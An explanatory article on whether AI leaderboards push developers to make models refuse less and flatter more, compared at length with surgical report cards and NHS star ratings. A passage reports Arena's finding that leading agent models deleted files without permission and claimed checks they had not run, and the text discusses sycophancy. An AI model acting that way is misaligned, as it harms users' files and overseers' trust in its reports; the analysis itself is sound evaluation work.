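# How public leaderboards push developers to trade safety for ranking

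## How AI model rankings and surgical report cards work

An AI leaderboard is a public list that ranks AI models by a score. Most of these models are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. There are too many for any buyer to try them all. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), for example, has new entries on more than half the days of October 2026. Buyers and journalists rely on rankings instead, and developers want their models to rank high. One worry is that developers make their models less safe to improve their rankings, by having them refuse fewer dangerous requests, warn users less and flatter them more.

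The best-known ranking of chatbots dates only from 2023, so there has been little time to observe how companies respond. Surgery has a longer record because New York State has published each hospital's death rate after heart surgery since 1990, and researchers have studied how the listed surgeons and hospitals responded.

### Votes, ability tests and safety tests

Arena, the best-known leaderboard, ranks models by users' votes for the answers they prefer, and nobody at Arena marks the answers right or wrong. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it as Chatbot Arena, which was later renamed LMArena and then Arena. At the launch, Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, ranked nine models using 4,700 votes from about a week. The text leaderboard that Arena (2026) posted on November 22 covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Arena also has leaderboards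 for web search, programming, images and video.

Other rankings rest on tests with fixed questions or tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis combines nine such tests into a single Intelligence Index. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, office work, programming, science and general knowledge each make up a quarter of the current version. On one of the nine, HLE-Diamond, a model answers 1,000 questions and a second model checks each reply against the correct one. The largest office-work test, with 15% of the total weight, includes comparisons in which AI judges pick the better of two submissions, partly on how professional they look, so presentation can earn points in this index too.

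A smaller group of rankings uses safety tests. For Scale AI's *Fortress*, people with experience in attacking AI systems wrote 500 prompts designed to extract help with weapons, terrorism or crime. Each is paired with a harmless prompt on a similar topic. Three AI judges assess a model's answers using four to seven yes-or-no questions per prompt about whether the answer gives usable help to a wrongdoer. The model's risk score is the average percentage of "yes" verdicts, and its over-refusal score is the percentage of harmless prompts it refuses. Scale AI ranks the models by risk alone and prints the over-refusal score beside it, so a model that refused everything would come first.

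### From a prompt to a score

A battle on Arena begins when a user types a prompt on any subject. Arena picks two models and shows their answers side by side without names. The user votes for the better answer or clicks "tie" or "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024, *Chatbot Arena*). An undecided user can keep chatting with both models before voting. Arena shows the names after the vote and, according to its *FAQ*, doesn't count votes that users cast after seeing them. Chiang and colleagues also filtered out conversations that mentioned a model's or a company's name.

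Most battles are short. In the data up to January 2024, Chiang and colleagues counted an average of 1.3 exchanges per conversation and 269 tokens per answer, or roughly 200 words. Voters usually judge an answer within moments of reading it, before acting on it. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe to take together can see at once that an answer is clear and friendly, but may never learn whether it was right. The votes still reflect more than taste, since the same researchers found that they agreed well with expert raters.

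A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking by paired comparisons. Every model receives a number, the Arena score, and the gap between two numbers fixes the chance that one model beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((B − A)/400))

Here A and B are the two models' scores. Arena's software estimates them by looking for the set of scores that makes users' actual votes most probable. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding 50 points to every model would not change the predictions. The 400 is a convention from chess's Elo ratings. It makes a 400-point gap equal to odds of ten to one, as the version of the formula in *ArtifactArena* (2026) shows.

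Arena's first table used Elo's own procedure, which adjusts both ratings after every match, so the final ratings depend on the order of the matches. This drawback led *GenAI Arena* (2024), a similar project for generative models, to adopt Bradley-Terry as well. Arena's current fit also includes style control, which corrects for the length and formatting of answers.

The leading models were close together in the standings of November 22. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1,527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was tenth with 1,501. Under the formula, that 26-point gap means the leader should win 53.7% of battles between the two, excluding ties. Against the second-place model, which was 7 points behind, it should win 51%. Even Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points, should beat the leader about 22% of the time.

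These figures matter for safety. The tenth-place model would draw level with the leader if a change in its manner won it four more of every hundred battles between them. That change could be a warmer tone or answering requests it used to refuse, and it would not have to make the model more capable. This calculation is not evidence that any developer has made such a change.

### What a high place is worth

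Press coverage is the easiest benefit to document. In July 2026, Elmarhar (2026) reported in *The World's Best AI Models Have a New King*, an article in the newspaper La Nouvelle Tribune, that Anthropic held the top five places on Arena. In November, the stock pages of a Chinese finance site carried 金融界's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly article on Arena's standings. Its headline announced Gemini 4 Carbon's strong debut in first place, although the article said the model led another Google model by only 4 points, which was within the margin of error and made the two joint first. A 4-point lead means an expected win rate of 50.6%.

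Arena helps buyers by printing prices next to the scores and picking models for different budgets. It labelled one of its November picks, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, "Daily Driver" and noted that it came close to the best models at a tenth of the price. Developers and other companies also pay Arena to evaluate models. Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that this service brings in $100 million in annualised revenue and that every major lab uses the leaderboard.

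The link to investors is less direct. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argue that benchmarks heavily influence research directions and funding decisions, and that Arena holds "enormous sway" over the media and the AI industry. Several of these researchers work for Cohere, a developer whose models Arena ranks, so they know the pressure at first hand but also have a stake in the matter. These sources show that people watch the rankings closely, which is reason enough for a developer to care, but none measures how many customers or how much capital a higher ranking brings.

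### What developers could give up

A refusal is an answer in which a model declines a request because fulfilling it could do harm. Suppose a user on Arena asks how to grow anthrax at home, and one model refuses while the other explains how. The user, who wanted the instructions, then votes between the two answers.

However, a model can refuse less often without becoming less safe, because many refusals are mistakes. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it looks harmful, as when a programmer asks how to kill a frozen process and the model refuses because of the word "kill". The test in Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* entry uses 450 prompts, pairing harmless requests like this one with unsafe requests that resemble them, so that researchers can detect both over-refusal and compliance with unsafe requests. Removing only over-refusals makes a model more useful without harming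 anyone.

Scale AI's figures for some older models from Anthropic include examples of both outcomes:

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Risk score (lower is safer) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.1% | 13.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.5% | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 13.2% | 30.4 |
| Claude Opus 4, reasoning mode | 1.9% | 24.8 |

Between the two Sonnet models, refusals of harmless prompts fell by more than three quarters while the risk score nearly tripled. Opus 4 refused far fewer harmless prompts than Haiku, an older and smaller model, and its risk score was also somewhat lower. Counting only these refusals would show an improvement in both pairs. The scores don't show why the models differ, and a leaderboard may have had nothing to do with it.

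Caution includes more than refusal. It also covers warnings, stated uncertainty, checking with the user before acting, and abstention, which means answering "I don't know" instead of guessing. If a test counts only correct answers, a guess about the year an obscure treaty came into force might earn a point, but "I don't know" never will. Artificial Analysis reduces this disadvantage in one of its nine tests, where accuracy makes up 10% of the index and a low rate of hallucination, meaning false statements presented as fact, makes up another 5%.

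Checking before acting matters most for agents, models that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Asking before deleting a folder slows an agent down and may make it seem timid to an impatient user, but an agent that never asks will eventually delete the wrong folder. Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 real sessions for its Alignment Index, which ranks agents by failures of this kind. It found that even leading models deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks that they had not.

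An answer with headings, bullet points and a compliment on the question takes longer to read than a four-sentence answer with the same facts, but it does no other harm. The harm begins when a pleasing manner becomes sycophancy, which means telling users what pleases them even when it is inaccurate or against their interests. For example, a user who plans to stop taking a prescribed medicine may well prefer the model that praises the decision.

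### Report cards for heart surgery

In health care, a report card is a published table of results, such as death rates, for named hospitals or surgeons. In a history of New York's programme, Hannan and colleagues recount that in 1988 the state's health commissioner saw data in which deaths and complications after heart surgery varied widely between hospitals, year after year. Hospitals with worse results might have been giving worse care or operating on sicker patients. To find out, the state set up a register in 1989 that recorded how ill patients were before surgery. In 1990 it first released hospitals' death rates adjusted for that information.

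The health department at first gave the New York Times the figures with numbers in place of the hospitals' names, according to Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group. The names came out the next day. Figures for individual surgeons followed in 1991, after a lawsuit under freedom of information law, and newspapers printed the results as rankings on their front pages.

The published figure for bypass surgery, an operation that routes blood around blocked arteries of the heart, is the risk-adjusted mortality rate:

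risk-adjusted mortality rate = (observed deaths / expected deaths) × average death rate

Statisticians use records from the whole state to estimate how much each recorded risk, such as age or a weak heart, adds to a patient's chance of dying. They then add up these chances for all of a surgeon's patients to get the expected number of deaths. Suppose a surgeon operates on 200 rather sick patients, of whom 8 are expected to die and 6 do. The raw death rate is 3%, which is worse than the state average of 2.5%, but the adjusted rate is 6/8 × 2.5%, or about 1.9%, which is better than average. The adjustment includes only recorded risks, so any unrecorded risk counts against the surgeon.

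Small differences caused the same problem in surgical report cards as on Arena. Mount Sinai points out that almost all hospitals and surgeons are statistically indistinguishable in every round of results, that a death rate of 2.2% rather than 2.4% is no evidence of better care, and that most changes in rank are due to chance. Its own hospitals appear in these tables, so it has a reason to play them down, but the statistical point is hard to dispute when each surgeon has only a few deaths a year.

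Surgical report cards count only the patients a surgeon operates on, whereas voters in an AI model battle still judge a model that declines a request. If rankings change behaviour, they should push surgeons to refuse more often and models to refuse less often.

New York's experience with surgical report cards is useful for judging AI rankings because many other states published none at the time. Researchers could therefore measure how surgeons and hospitals responded to publication by comparing them with those in states without report cards. They needed this comparison because deaths after bypass surgery also fell in those states.

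## Which patients surgeons turned away once death rates were published

Risk avoidance means turning away cases that are likely to hurt one's published score. New York's surgeons could do this because if a surgeon declined a patient who then died at home, the death did not appear in anyone's figures.

### How a surgeon gains by declining a patient

Take a surgeon who performs 100 operations in a year. Statisticians expect 2 of the patients to die, 2 do die, and the average death rate is 2%, so the surgeon's risk-adjusted mortality rate is 2.0%. Five more patients then ask for surgery. Each has a true risk of 20%, but the adjustment credits only 10%. It may record that a patient has diabetes, for example, but not how severe the diabetes is, which the surgeon can see. Operating on all five adds half a death to the expected total and, on average, one death to the observed total:

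(2 + 1) / (2 + 0.5) × 2% = 2.4%

The surgeon is as skilled as before but now looks a fifth worse. If 40% of such patients would die without surgery, operating on the five would prevent one death on average, but a surgeon who cared only about the published rate would turn them away.

Better records would remove the bias, but luck would still affect the surgeon's rate. If the adjustment credited the full 20%, the expected total would rise to 3 and the rate would stay at 2.0% on average. If the surgeon's other results stayed the same, two or more deaths among the five patients (a 26% chance) would push the rate to about 2.7% or higher, and no deaths (a 33% chance) would lower it to 1.3%. The surgeon may worry more about the higher rate than they value the lower one. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) point out in *Is More Information Better?* that a few unlucky deaths can put a surgeon at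 the bottom of the list and ruin their reputation, while a few lucky survivals bring a smaller benefit.

They also describe a motive that applies mainly to weaker surgeons, who can hide their lesser skill by avoiding very sick patients. If skill matters most when patients are very sick, a mediocre surgeon who treats mostly healthy people will have almost the same results as an excellent one.

### What doctors reported about refusals

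Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for bypass surgery in 1992. Three years later, Schneider and Epstein surveyed a random half of the state's cardiologists and heart surgeons for *Influence of Cardiac-Surgery Performance Reports on Referral Practices and Access to Care* (1996). Of the surgeons who responded, 63% said they had become less willing to operate on severely ill patients who needed a bypass. Among responding cardiologists, who refer patients to surgeons, 59% said it had become harder to find a surgeon for such patients.

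The doctors also disliked the report card. 79% of respondents complained of inadequate risk adjustment, and 87% of the cardiologists said the published rates had little or no influence on where they sent patients. Their dislike gave them a reason to exaggerate the harm, although the surgeons were admitting to something that reflected badly on them.

*Public reporting of surgical mortality* (Burack et al., 1999) describes an anonymous questionnaire sent in 1997 to all 150 heart surgeons in New York State, 104 of whom replied. Of these, 62% said they had refused to operate on at least one high-risk bypass patient in the previous year, primarily because of public reporting. Yet 70% said their practice had not changed. Both answers can be true if a typical surgeon refused one or two patients out of a hundred or more.

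Refusals were more common among surgeons with less than ten years in practice and those with fewer than 100 cases a year. This makes sense, since one extra death doubles the rate of a surgeon who expects only one. The researchers also asked about surgery for a torn aorta, the body's main artery, because New York published no death rates for it. Surgeons left a significantly higher percentage of high-risk bypass patients without surgery than of patients with a torn aorta. This suggests that publishing death rates may have contributed to refusals, but the comparison is imperfect because a torn aorta often kills within days, while many bypass patients can manage on drugs for longer.

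Cardiologists who perform angioplasty gave similar answers. The procedure opens a narrowed heart artery with a small balloon, without open surgery. Narins and colleagues (2005), in *The influence of public reporting of outcome data on medical decision making*, sent an anonymous questionnaire to every doctor in New York's latest angioplasty report. According to HealthDay's *Some Doctors Avoid Heart Procedure for Risky Patients*, 120 of the 186 replied. Of these, 79% said publication influenced their decisions about high-risk patients, and 83% thought some patients who might benefit from angioplasty would not get it. Narins told HealthDay that no doctor would openly refuse a patient for the sake of appearances, but that the thought might be in the back of their mind.

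British surgeons were somewhat less likely to report turning away high-risk patients. In a survey of 115 specialists, 30% said they had recommended treatment without surgery to such patients to avoid a poor rating. The heart surgeon Samer Nashef describes the survey in a book summarised in CTSNet's *One in Three Heart Surgeons Refuse Difficult Operations*.

These surveys are strong evidence that surgeons refused patients, but they don't show how many patients went without treatment. If the 62% of 104 New York surgeons who reported refusing patients each refused one, that makes about 64 refusals in a year, few compared with the 1,391 high-risk patients who had bypass surgery in the state in 1992. The true number of refusals may be several times higher, since some surgeons refused more than one patient. But some of those patients may have found another surgeon, and surveys of surgeons can't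 measure that.

### Bypass patients who left New York

If New York's surgeons were refusing very sick patients, some of those patients might have gone elsewhere. *Outmigration for Coronary Bypass Surgery in an Era of Public Dissemination of Clinical Outcomes* (Omoigui, Miller and colleagues, 1996) examined 9,442 bypass operations from 1989 to 1993 at the Cleveland Clinic, a large heart centre in Ohio. Of these, 482 were on patients from New York. Among the New Yorkers, 44% had already had open-heart surgery, which makes another operation more dangerous, compared with 21.5% of the Ohio patients. The death rate was 5.2% for New Yorkers, 2.9% for Ohioans and 3.1% for patients from other states. No such differences were apparent between 1980 and 1988.

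*Risk Aversion and Public Reporting. Part 1*, a 2017 review by Shahian, Jacobs and colleagues, reports that the number of New Yorkers at the clinic also grew, from about 61 a year in the 1980s to 96 a year in the study period. It also lists several objections to the study. The 482 patients were only 0.65% of the New Yorkers who had bypass surgery in those years. The study counts 1989 and 1990 as years of publication, but the first report came out in December 1990. New York's doctors had long been sending patients to Cleveland, and the expected death rate of those patients rose only slightly after publication.

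Some of these objections came from Mark Chassin and Edward Hannan, who had helped build New York's reporting system and so had a reason to defend it. That doesn't weaken the objection about numbers, because even if surgeons in New York had refused all 482 patients, the effect on access to surgery across the state would have been tiny.

*The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling on access* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) checked whether more patients were leaving the state for surgery. It used records from Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, which cover patients wherever they have surgery. Between 1987 and 1992, the share of New York's elderly bypass patients who had the operation in another state fell from 12.5% to 11.3%. Elderly heart attack patients in New York also became more likely to have a bypass. Deaths within 30 days of the operation,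 not adjusted for risk, fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationwide.

Hannan and colleagues had already reported in 1994 that New York's mortality had fallen steeply. Omoigui and colleagues put the drop in risk-adjusted mortality at 41% between 1989 and 1992. Hannan's group also found that the number of high-risk bypass patients, those with an expected death rate of at least 7.5%, rose by 73% between 1990 and 1992, from 804 to 1,391, while the number of low-risk patients rose by only 11.4%. Part of the high-risk increase may have come from hospitals recording risks more thoroughly once their reputations depended on it. Still, if surgeons had widely refused high-risk patients, the number should have fallen.

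### Following heart attack patients instead

Most of this evidence describes people who had the operation. If surgeons turn away the patients most likely to die, the death rate among the remaining patients falls even if nobody's care has improved. Dranove and colleagues therefore started with heart attack patients, whom surgeons cannot choose. Almost everyone who survives the first minutes of a heart attack goes to a hospital, usually the nearest one. Publishing surgeons' death rates should not affect who has a heart attack, but it could affect how doctors treat those patients.

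The researchers used Medicare records from 1987 to 1994 for elderly patients, about 1.77 million with heart attacks and 968,000 who had bypass surgery. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, where death rates were public, with changes in other states over the same years. This method, known as difference-in-differences, removes the effect of national trends such as better drugs, as long as the two groups of states would otherwise have changed in parallel.

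As a measure of how sick patients were, they took hospital spending in the year before treatment. The raw figures already point to a shift:

| Change in earlier hospital spending, 1990 to 1994 | Heart attack patients | Bypass patients |
|---|---|---|
| New York and Pennsylvania | +8.5% | −7.0% |
| Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey | +8.6% | −1.6% |
| All states except New York and Pennsylvania | +9.4% | +0.1% |

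Heart attack patients changed in much the same way everywhere, but in the two states with report cards, the patients who had bypass surgery were healthier than before. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that publication lowered the average severity of bypass patients' illness by 4% to 5%.

Most of the shift came from extra operations on healthier people rather than fewer operations on sicker people. Among heart attack patients who had not been in hospital the year before, the chance of a bypass rose by 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points, depending on when the researchers assumed that New York's reports took effect. It hardly changed among those who had been in hospital, and so were probably sicker. The researchers found a drop for sicker patients, of about 1 percentage point, only when they used the three neighbouring states as the comparison.

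The evidence of a loss is clearer for angioplasty. The share of sicker patients who had the procedure within a year fell by 1.5 to 1.7 percentage points, from a base of 8.8%. Doctors in the two states also became slower to start invasive treatment.

Sicker patients then did worse. Their readmission rate for heart failure rose by about 2 percentage points, and their rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about half a point. Their death rate rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis, but the change was not significant in the other. Healthier patients did slightly better.

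The increase in heart failure readmissions is surprisingly large. For every hundred sicker patients, there were about two extra readmissions and fewer than two lost angioplasties, so avoided procedures alone can hardly explain it. Dranove and colleagues think that delays and other changes, which the records don't show, added to the harm. That is possible, but unrelated changes in New York and Pennsylvania after 1990 could also have contributed. Dranove and colleagues tested for this by allowing the two states a separate long-term trend, and the increase in heart complications among sicker patients remained.

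### Why the bypass studies disagree

Some of the apparent conflict between the findings arises because the researchers often counted different patients. When Dranove and colleagues repeated their analysis on bypass patients alone, as earlier researchers had done, they found that publishing death rates lowered deaths within a year by about one percentage point. Peterson and colleagues had found a similar drop, of 0.7 points, in deaths within 30 days. Peterson's team credited better surgery, while Dranove's team thought surgeons had chosen healthier patients. Both explanations may be partly right, since a hospital can choose healthier patients and also improve its care.

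The findings also depend on the comparison group. The 41% fall in New York's death rate is measured against the state's own earlier rate, so it includes the effects of every medical advance in those years. Omoigui's team studied patients at one Ohio hospital, and the New Yorkers who travelled there were hardly typical. Comparing whole states avoids both problems, but only two states had report cards of this kind, so there are few cases to compare.

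New York's register records about 40 medical conditions, while Dranove's team judged how sick patients were by their earlier hospital spending. Shahian and colleagues call that measure idiosyncratic, and it is crude. It can miss a dangerously weak heart in a patient who has never been in hospital, and overstate the risk of a bypass for a fairly safe candidate who spent a month there with a broken hip. But it has one advantage over the register, because hospitals had no reason to inflate last year's bills to improve their death rates.

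The gap between surveys and records probably has a simpler explanation. When a cautious surgeon refuses a patient and a colleague accepts, the survey counts a refusal but the state's records still show an operation. Several studies suggest that this was common:

- In New York between 1997 and 1999, patients at higher risk were more likely to have surgeons with better results, according to a study by Glance and colleagues that Shahian's team summarise.
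- In New York and Pennsylvania, average severity fell among bypass patients in general but stayed roughly constant at teaching hospitals, which probably had better surgeons (Dranove's team used them as a stand-in for high quality).
- In California, hospitals with high published death rates later operated on less sick patients, while the expected death rate for the whole state remained stable.

A refusal may have helped patients who found a better surgeon, but searching for another surgeon takes time, and not everyone can travel.

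Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, found a different pattern when they compared hospitals within New York. In the year after the state first named a hospital as having unusually high mortality, the hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, or a tenth of the average hospital's volume. The loss was entirely among patients with below-average risk. If surgeons at these hospitals had been turning away the sickest patients, the number of high-risk patients should have fallen. Healthier patients, who have more time to look around, may simply have chosen another hospital. However, the data begin in 1991, so they would not show a change among surgeons who had already become more cautious when the first reports appeared.

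Evidence from elsewhere also gives little support to the idea that many patients lost access to bypass surgery. *Do Bad Report Cards Have Consequences* (2011), a Pennsylvania study summarised by the American College of Cardiology, found no apparent change in the kind of patients who had the operation, although patients avoided surgeons with poor ratings. In north-west England, Bridgewater and colleagues studied 25,730 bypass patients between 1997 and 2005. The share at high or very high risk rose from 15.4% to 18.2% after publication began.

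Black and Hispanic patients in New York may still have lost out. Werner and colleagues, whose work Shahian and colleagues also summarise, compared the state with others and found that after publication the gap in bypass surgery between white and black patients widened by 2 percentage points, and the gap between white and Hispanic patients by 3.4 points. The average can stay stable while some people gain access and others lose it.

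### Angioplasty after a heart attack

Researchers have found stronger evidence of risk avoidance in angioplasty. *Association of public reporting for percutaneous coronary intervention with utilization and outcomes* (Joynt, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2012) compared heart attack patients in New York, Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which published angioplasty results, with those in seven nearby states that did not. The study covered 49,660 Medicare patients in the reporting states and 48,142 in the others between 2002 and 2010, according to an American College of Cardiology summary (2012).

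In 2010, the odds that a patient received angioplasty were 18% lower in states that published death rates than in other states. If 40% of patients had the procedure in the other states, about 35% would have had it in the publishing states. Patients whose hearts had stopped or who were in cardiogenic shock, a condition in which the heart pumps too little blood to keep the organs working, are among the most likely to die whatever the doctor does. Their odds of receiving angioplasty were 21% lower in the publishing states.

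States may differ in their medical habits for reasons unrelated to report cards, so it helps that Massachusetts can be compared before and after it began publishing. Its heart attack patients were at first about as likely to receive angioplasty as those in the comparison states. After publication began, their odds were 19% lower than in those states. The later estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from 53% lower to 38% higher, but the timing fits an effect of publication better than it fits a long-standing difference between states.

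Shahian and colleagues describe several other studies with similar findings. Apolito and colleagues compared 220 patients in cardiogenic shock in New York with 325 in other states. After adjusting for differences between the patients, they found that the odds of angioplasty were about half as high in New York. In Massachusetts, McCabe and colleagues found that after the state identified four hospitals as having too many deaths following angioplasty, the predicted risk of the patients those hospitals treated fell by 18% relative to other hospitals. This finding links the change in patients to a bad score more directly than a comparison of states can, although the records do not show whom the hospitals turned away.

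Some of the apparent differences may come from differing definitions. In an early comparison by Moscucci and colleagues, 2.56% of angioplasty patients in Michigan were in shock but only 0.38% in New York. New York had a much stricter definition of shock, so the real gap was probably smaller.

The largest study of angioplasty found no sign that doctors avoided high-risk patients. Cavender and colleagues examined 1.34 million procedures nationwide between 2009 and 2011. The average predicted death rate was 1.37% in states that published results and 1.39% in the others. But they had data only on patients who received angioplasty, so they could not tell whether doctors had refused others. Studies of all heart attack patients are better evidence on this question.

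Doctors have a plausible reason to be more cautious with angioplasty than with bypass surgery. Most deaths after angioplasty occur among heart attack patients, many of whom arrive close to death. A patient whose heart has stopped and restarted may have severe brain damage, which doctors cannot yet assess when they must decide whether to treat the artery. The patient may die of that damage even if the procedure goes perfectly, and the death still counts against the cardiologist.

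### Whether the avoided procedures would have helped

Some of the fall in treatment could be an improvement, because a doctor who declines a hopeless case may be sparing the patient a painful and useless procedure. In support of this view, Joynt and colleagues found fewer angioplasties in the states that published death rates, but no difference in overall deaths among heart attack patients. In a comment on the study, quoted in *Public Reporting Reduces PCI Rates in AMI Patients*, the cardiologist Mauro Moscucci suggested that some procedures that seem appropriate under current criteria might bring certain patients no added benefit.

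Death rates could be equal even if some of the avoided procedures would have helped patients. Some patients may have died because a doctor turned them away while others survived because hospitals took more care, and the two effects could cancel out.

Shahian's team summarise a study by Waldo and colleagues that compared heart attack patients from 2005 to 2011 in New York and Massachusetts, which published death rates, with those in six nearby states that did not. In the two publishing states, the odds of dying in hospital were 29% lower for patients who received angioplasty but 30% higher for those who did not. Withholding angioplasty from the sickest patients alone could produce this pattern, because it makes the treated group healthier and the untreated group sicker. But moving patients between groups cannot by itself change the total number of deaths, and the odds of dying were 21% higher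 for all heart attack patients together. The study had no data from before publication began, so hospitals or patients in the two states may have differed from the start.

The evidence of harm is strongest for patients in shock. They often die even with treatment, but opening the artery early gives them their best chance of survival. If doctors in New York treated these patients only about half as readily as doctors elsewhere, hopeless cases are unlikely to explain the whole difference, and some of the untreated patients probably died because they didn't get the procedure. The worse results that Dranove's team found among sicker bypass patients also suggest harm, but the study covered only two states and used a crude measure of illness.

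Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues (2026), in *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery*, call risk avoidance the most consistently documented unintended consequence of publication. They did not formally assess the quality of the studies, and they treat surgery and angioplasty largely together. Shahian and colleagues separate the two and conclude that the objective evidence of risk avoidance is much more consistent and compelling for angioplasty. The individual studies support that distinction. Many heart surgeons admitted refusing patients, but the records do not consistently show that fewer high-risk patients had bypass surgery as a result.

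Dranove and colleagues suggest that the problem lies partly in which patients the report cards counted. If a state published the death rate for everyone admitted with a heart attack, the figures would still include patients whom doctors declined to treat. California and Wisconsin reported deaths by illness in the early 1990s, and the researchers found no robust evidence that publication changed who had surgery there. This only weakly supports reporting by illness, because doctors may not have paid the reports much attention. Both states relied on less detailed hospital data, similar to what the federal government had already published for every state.

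## How hospitals changed the recorded figures, and what improved

A hospital's published death rate can fall because its doctors treat patients better, because its staff record more of the patients' illnesses, or because its weakest surgeons leave. Only better care is sure to help patients. Recording more illnesses does not by itself save anyone, and a surgeon who leaves may go on operating somewhere else. The hospital may also be refusing high-risk patients, and readers cannot separate these causes using a single published rate.

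### How recording more illness lowers a death rate

Hospitals supply the information about patients' illnesses that statisticians then use to judge them. Take again a surgeon with 2 deaths in 100 operations, 2 expected deaths and a rate of 2.0%, equal to the state average. Suppose the hospital tells its staff to go through patients' notes more carefully, and they start to record chronic lung disease in people whose mild breathing trouble nobody had written down before. If the extra diagnoses raise the expected number of deaths to 2.5, the rate becomes:

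2 / 2.5 × 2% = 1.6%

The surgeon now looks a fifth better, although just as many patients died.

This isn't necessarily dishonest. Some of those patients have the disease, and it was missing from their earlier records by mistake. But the line between a smoker's cough and chronic lung disease is vague, and a hospital has a reason to record the disease in every doubtful case.

If all hospitals did this and statisticians recalculated the risks every year, the advantage would vanish, because the diagnosis would cover milder cases and so add less to the expected deaths. But when a comparison across several years uses one set of risks throughout, fuller records make the whole state appear to improve.

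Hannan and colleagues reported that the share of New York bypass patients who died in hospital fell from 3.52% in 1989 to 2.78% in 1992, a drop of 21%. The risk-adjusted rate fell from 4.17% to 2.45%, or 41%. The adjusted rate fell more because, according to the records, the patients had become sicker. The four rates imply that their recorded risk rose by about a third.

If the patients really were that much sicker, New York's hospitals deserve credit for the full 41%. If the patients were no sicker and staff had only recorded more, the improvement was 21%, and recording could explain about half of the reported fall. It could explain more only if patients had become healthier. The true improvement was probably between 21% and 41%. Surgeons may have taken on harder cases as angioplasty replaced simple operations, but a one-third rise in patients' recorded risk is large for three years.

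Publishing the results does not explain all of the remaining 21% either, since deaths after bypass surgery also fell nationwide. The review *Cardiac surgery report cards* points out that hospitals were developing internal quality programmes at the same time, which might have worked just as well if the state had kept the results private.

### England's star ratings

England tried a much harsher form of publication. In 2001 the Department of Health began giving annual star ratings to organisations in the National Health Service (NHS), the tax-funded system that runs most British hospitals. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes a regime of "targets and terror". Each rating combined about 50 kinds of targets into one score that emphasised a few key targets, several of them for waiting times. Managers of badly rated organisations faced public shaming and a greater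 risk of losing their jobs. By the mid-2000s the system covered about 600 organisations.

The official figures improved quickly. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in an emergency department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, although more people were coming. Since 1996, ambulance services had had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. The target began to count towards their star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reached nearly 70%.

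Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland also assessed their hospitals, but they did not publish ratings to shame poor performers or tie direct rewards and penalties to the results. Their reported waiting times generally did not improve. In March 2003, 10% of people on Scottish waiting lists for planned hospital admission had waited more than a year. The figure was 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland, while England reported almost no waits that long. The comparison is good evidence that the English system had some effect, but English managers faced both published ratings and the threat of dismissal, so it can't separate the effects of the two.

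Part of the recorded improvement in England came from changes to the records. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" their response times. If times are recorded accurately, the number of calls should fall gradually as response times get longer. In these services it jumped at eight minutes and then dropped sharply, which strongly suggests that staff had recorded slightly late arrivals as within eight minutes. Services also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10% of their emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%.

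The National Audit Office, which checks government spending, reported in 2001 that nine NHS organisations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff following wrong instructions had made some of the changes, and others looked deliberate. The Audit Commission later spot-checked 41 organisations and found reporting errors at 19, with evidence of deliberate misreporting at three.

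Hospitals also met targets by moving the delay somewhere else. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside the emergency department until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which could keep those ambulances from responding to other emergencies. Another target required a hospital bed within 12 hours of an emergency admission, so hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds. Doctors reported that hospitals brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the period that counted for the score. Presumably, some emergency patients got faster care in those weeks while people waiting for surgery waited longer.

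The clearest harm occurred in the eye department of a large hospital. The department met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. Over two years, 25 patients lost their vision as a result, and the hospital probably failed to record others on its incident forms.

It is harder to establish how much really improved, because nobody systematically audited the figures and many came from the organisations under assessment. Surveys of emergency patients provide an independent check. The share who said they had spent less than four hours in the department rose from 69% in 2002/03 to 77% in 2004/05. The official figure for 2004/05 was 96%. Patients may misremember how long they waited, but the surveys suggest a real improvement that the official figures exaggerated.

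For planned admissions, most of the improvement was probably real. Deliberate misreporting at three of 41 organisations could hardly have hidden a backlog like the one in Wales. In a later work on the four UK health systems, quoted by LSE, Nicholas Timmins concluded that English waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". Bevan and Hood were less sure, writing in 2006 that nobody knew how far the improvements were genuine or how far losses elsewhere had offset them.

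Shorter waits were also weak evidence about the quality of medical care. Bevan and Hood cite a study by Rowan and colleagues that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care.

### Whether patients used the surgical ratings

New York's death rates did contain useful information about care. In *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery*, Jha and Epstein (2006) tested whether the latest available report would have helped patients choose a surgeon or hospital. Patients who picked a top performer were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter. MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share* gives their risk-adjusted death rates for surgeons as 1.58% in the top tenth and 3.20% in the bottom tenth.

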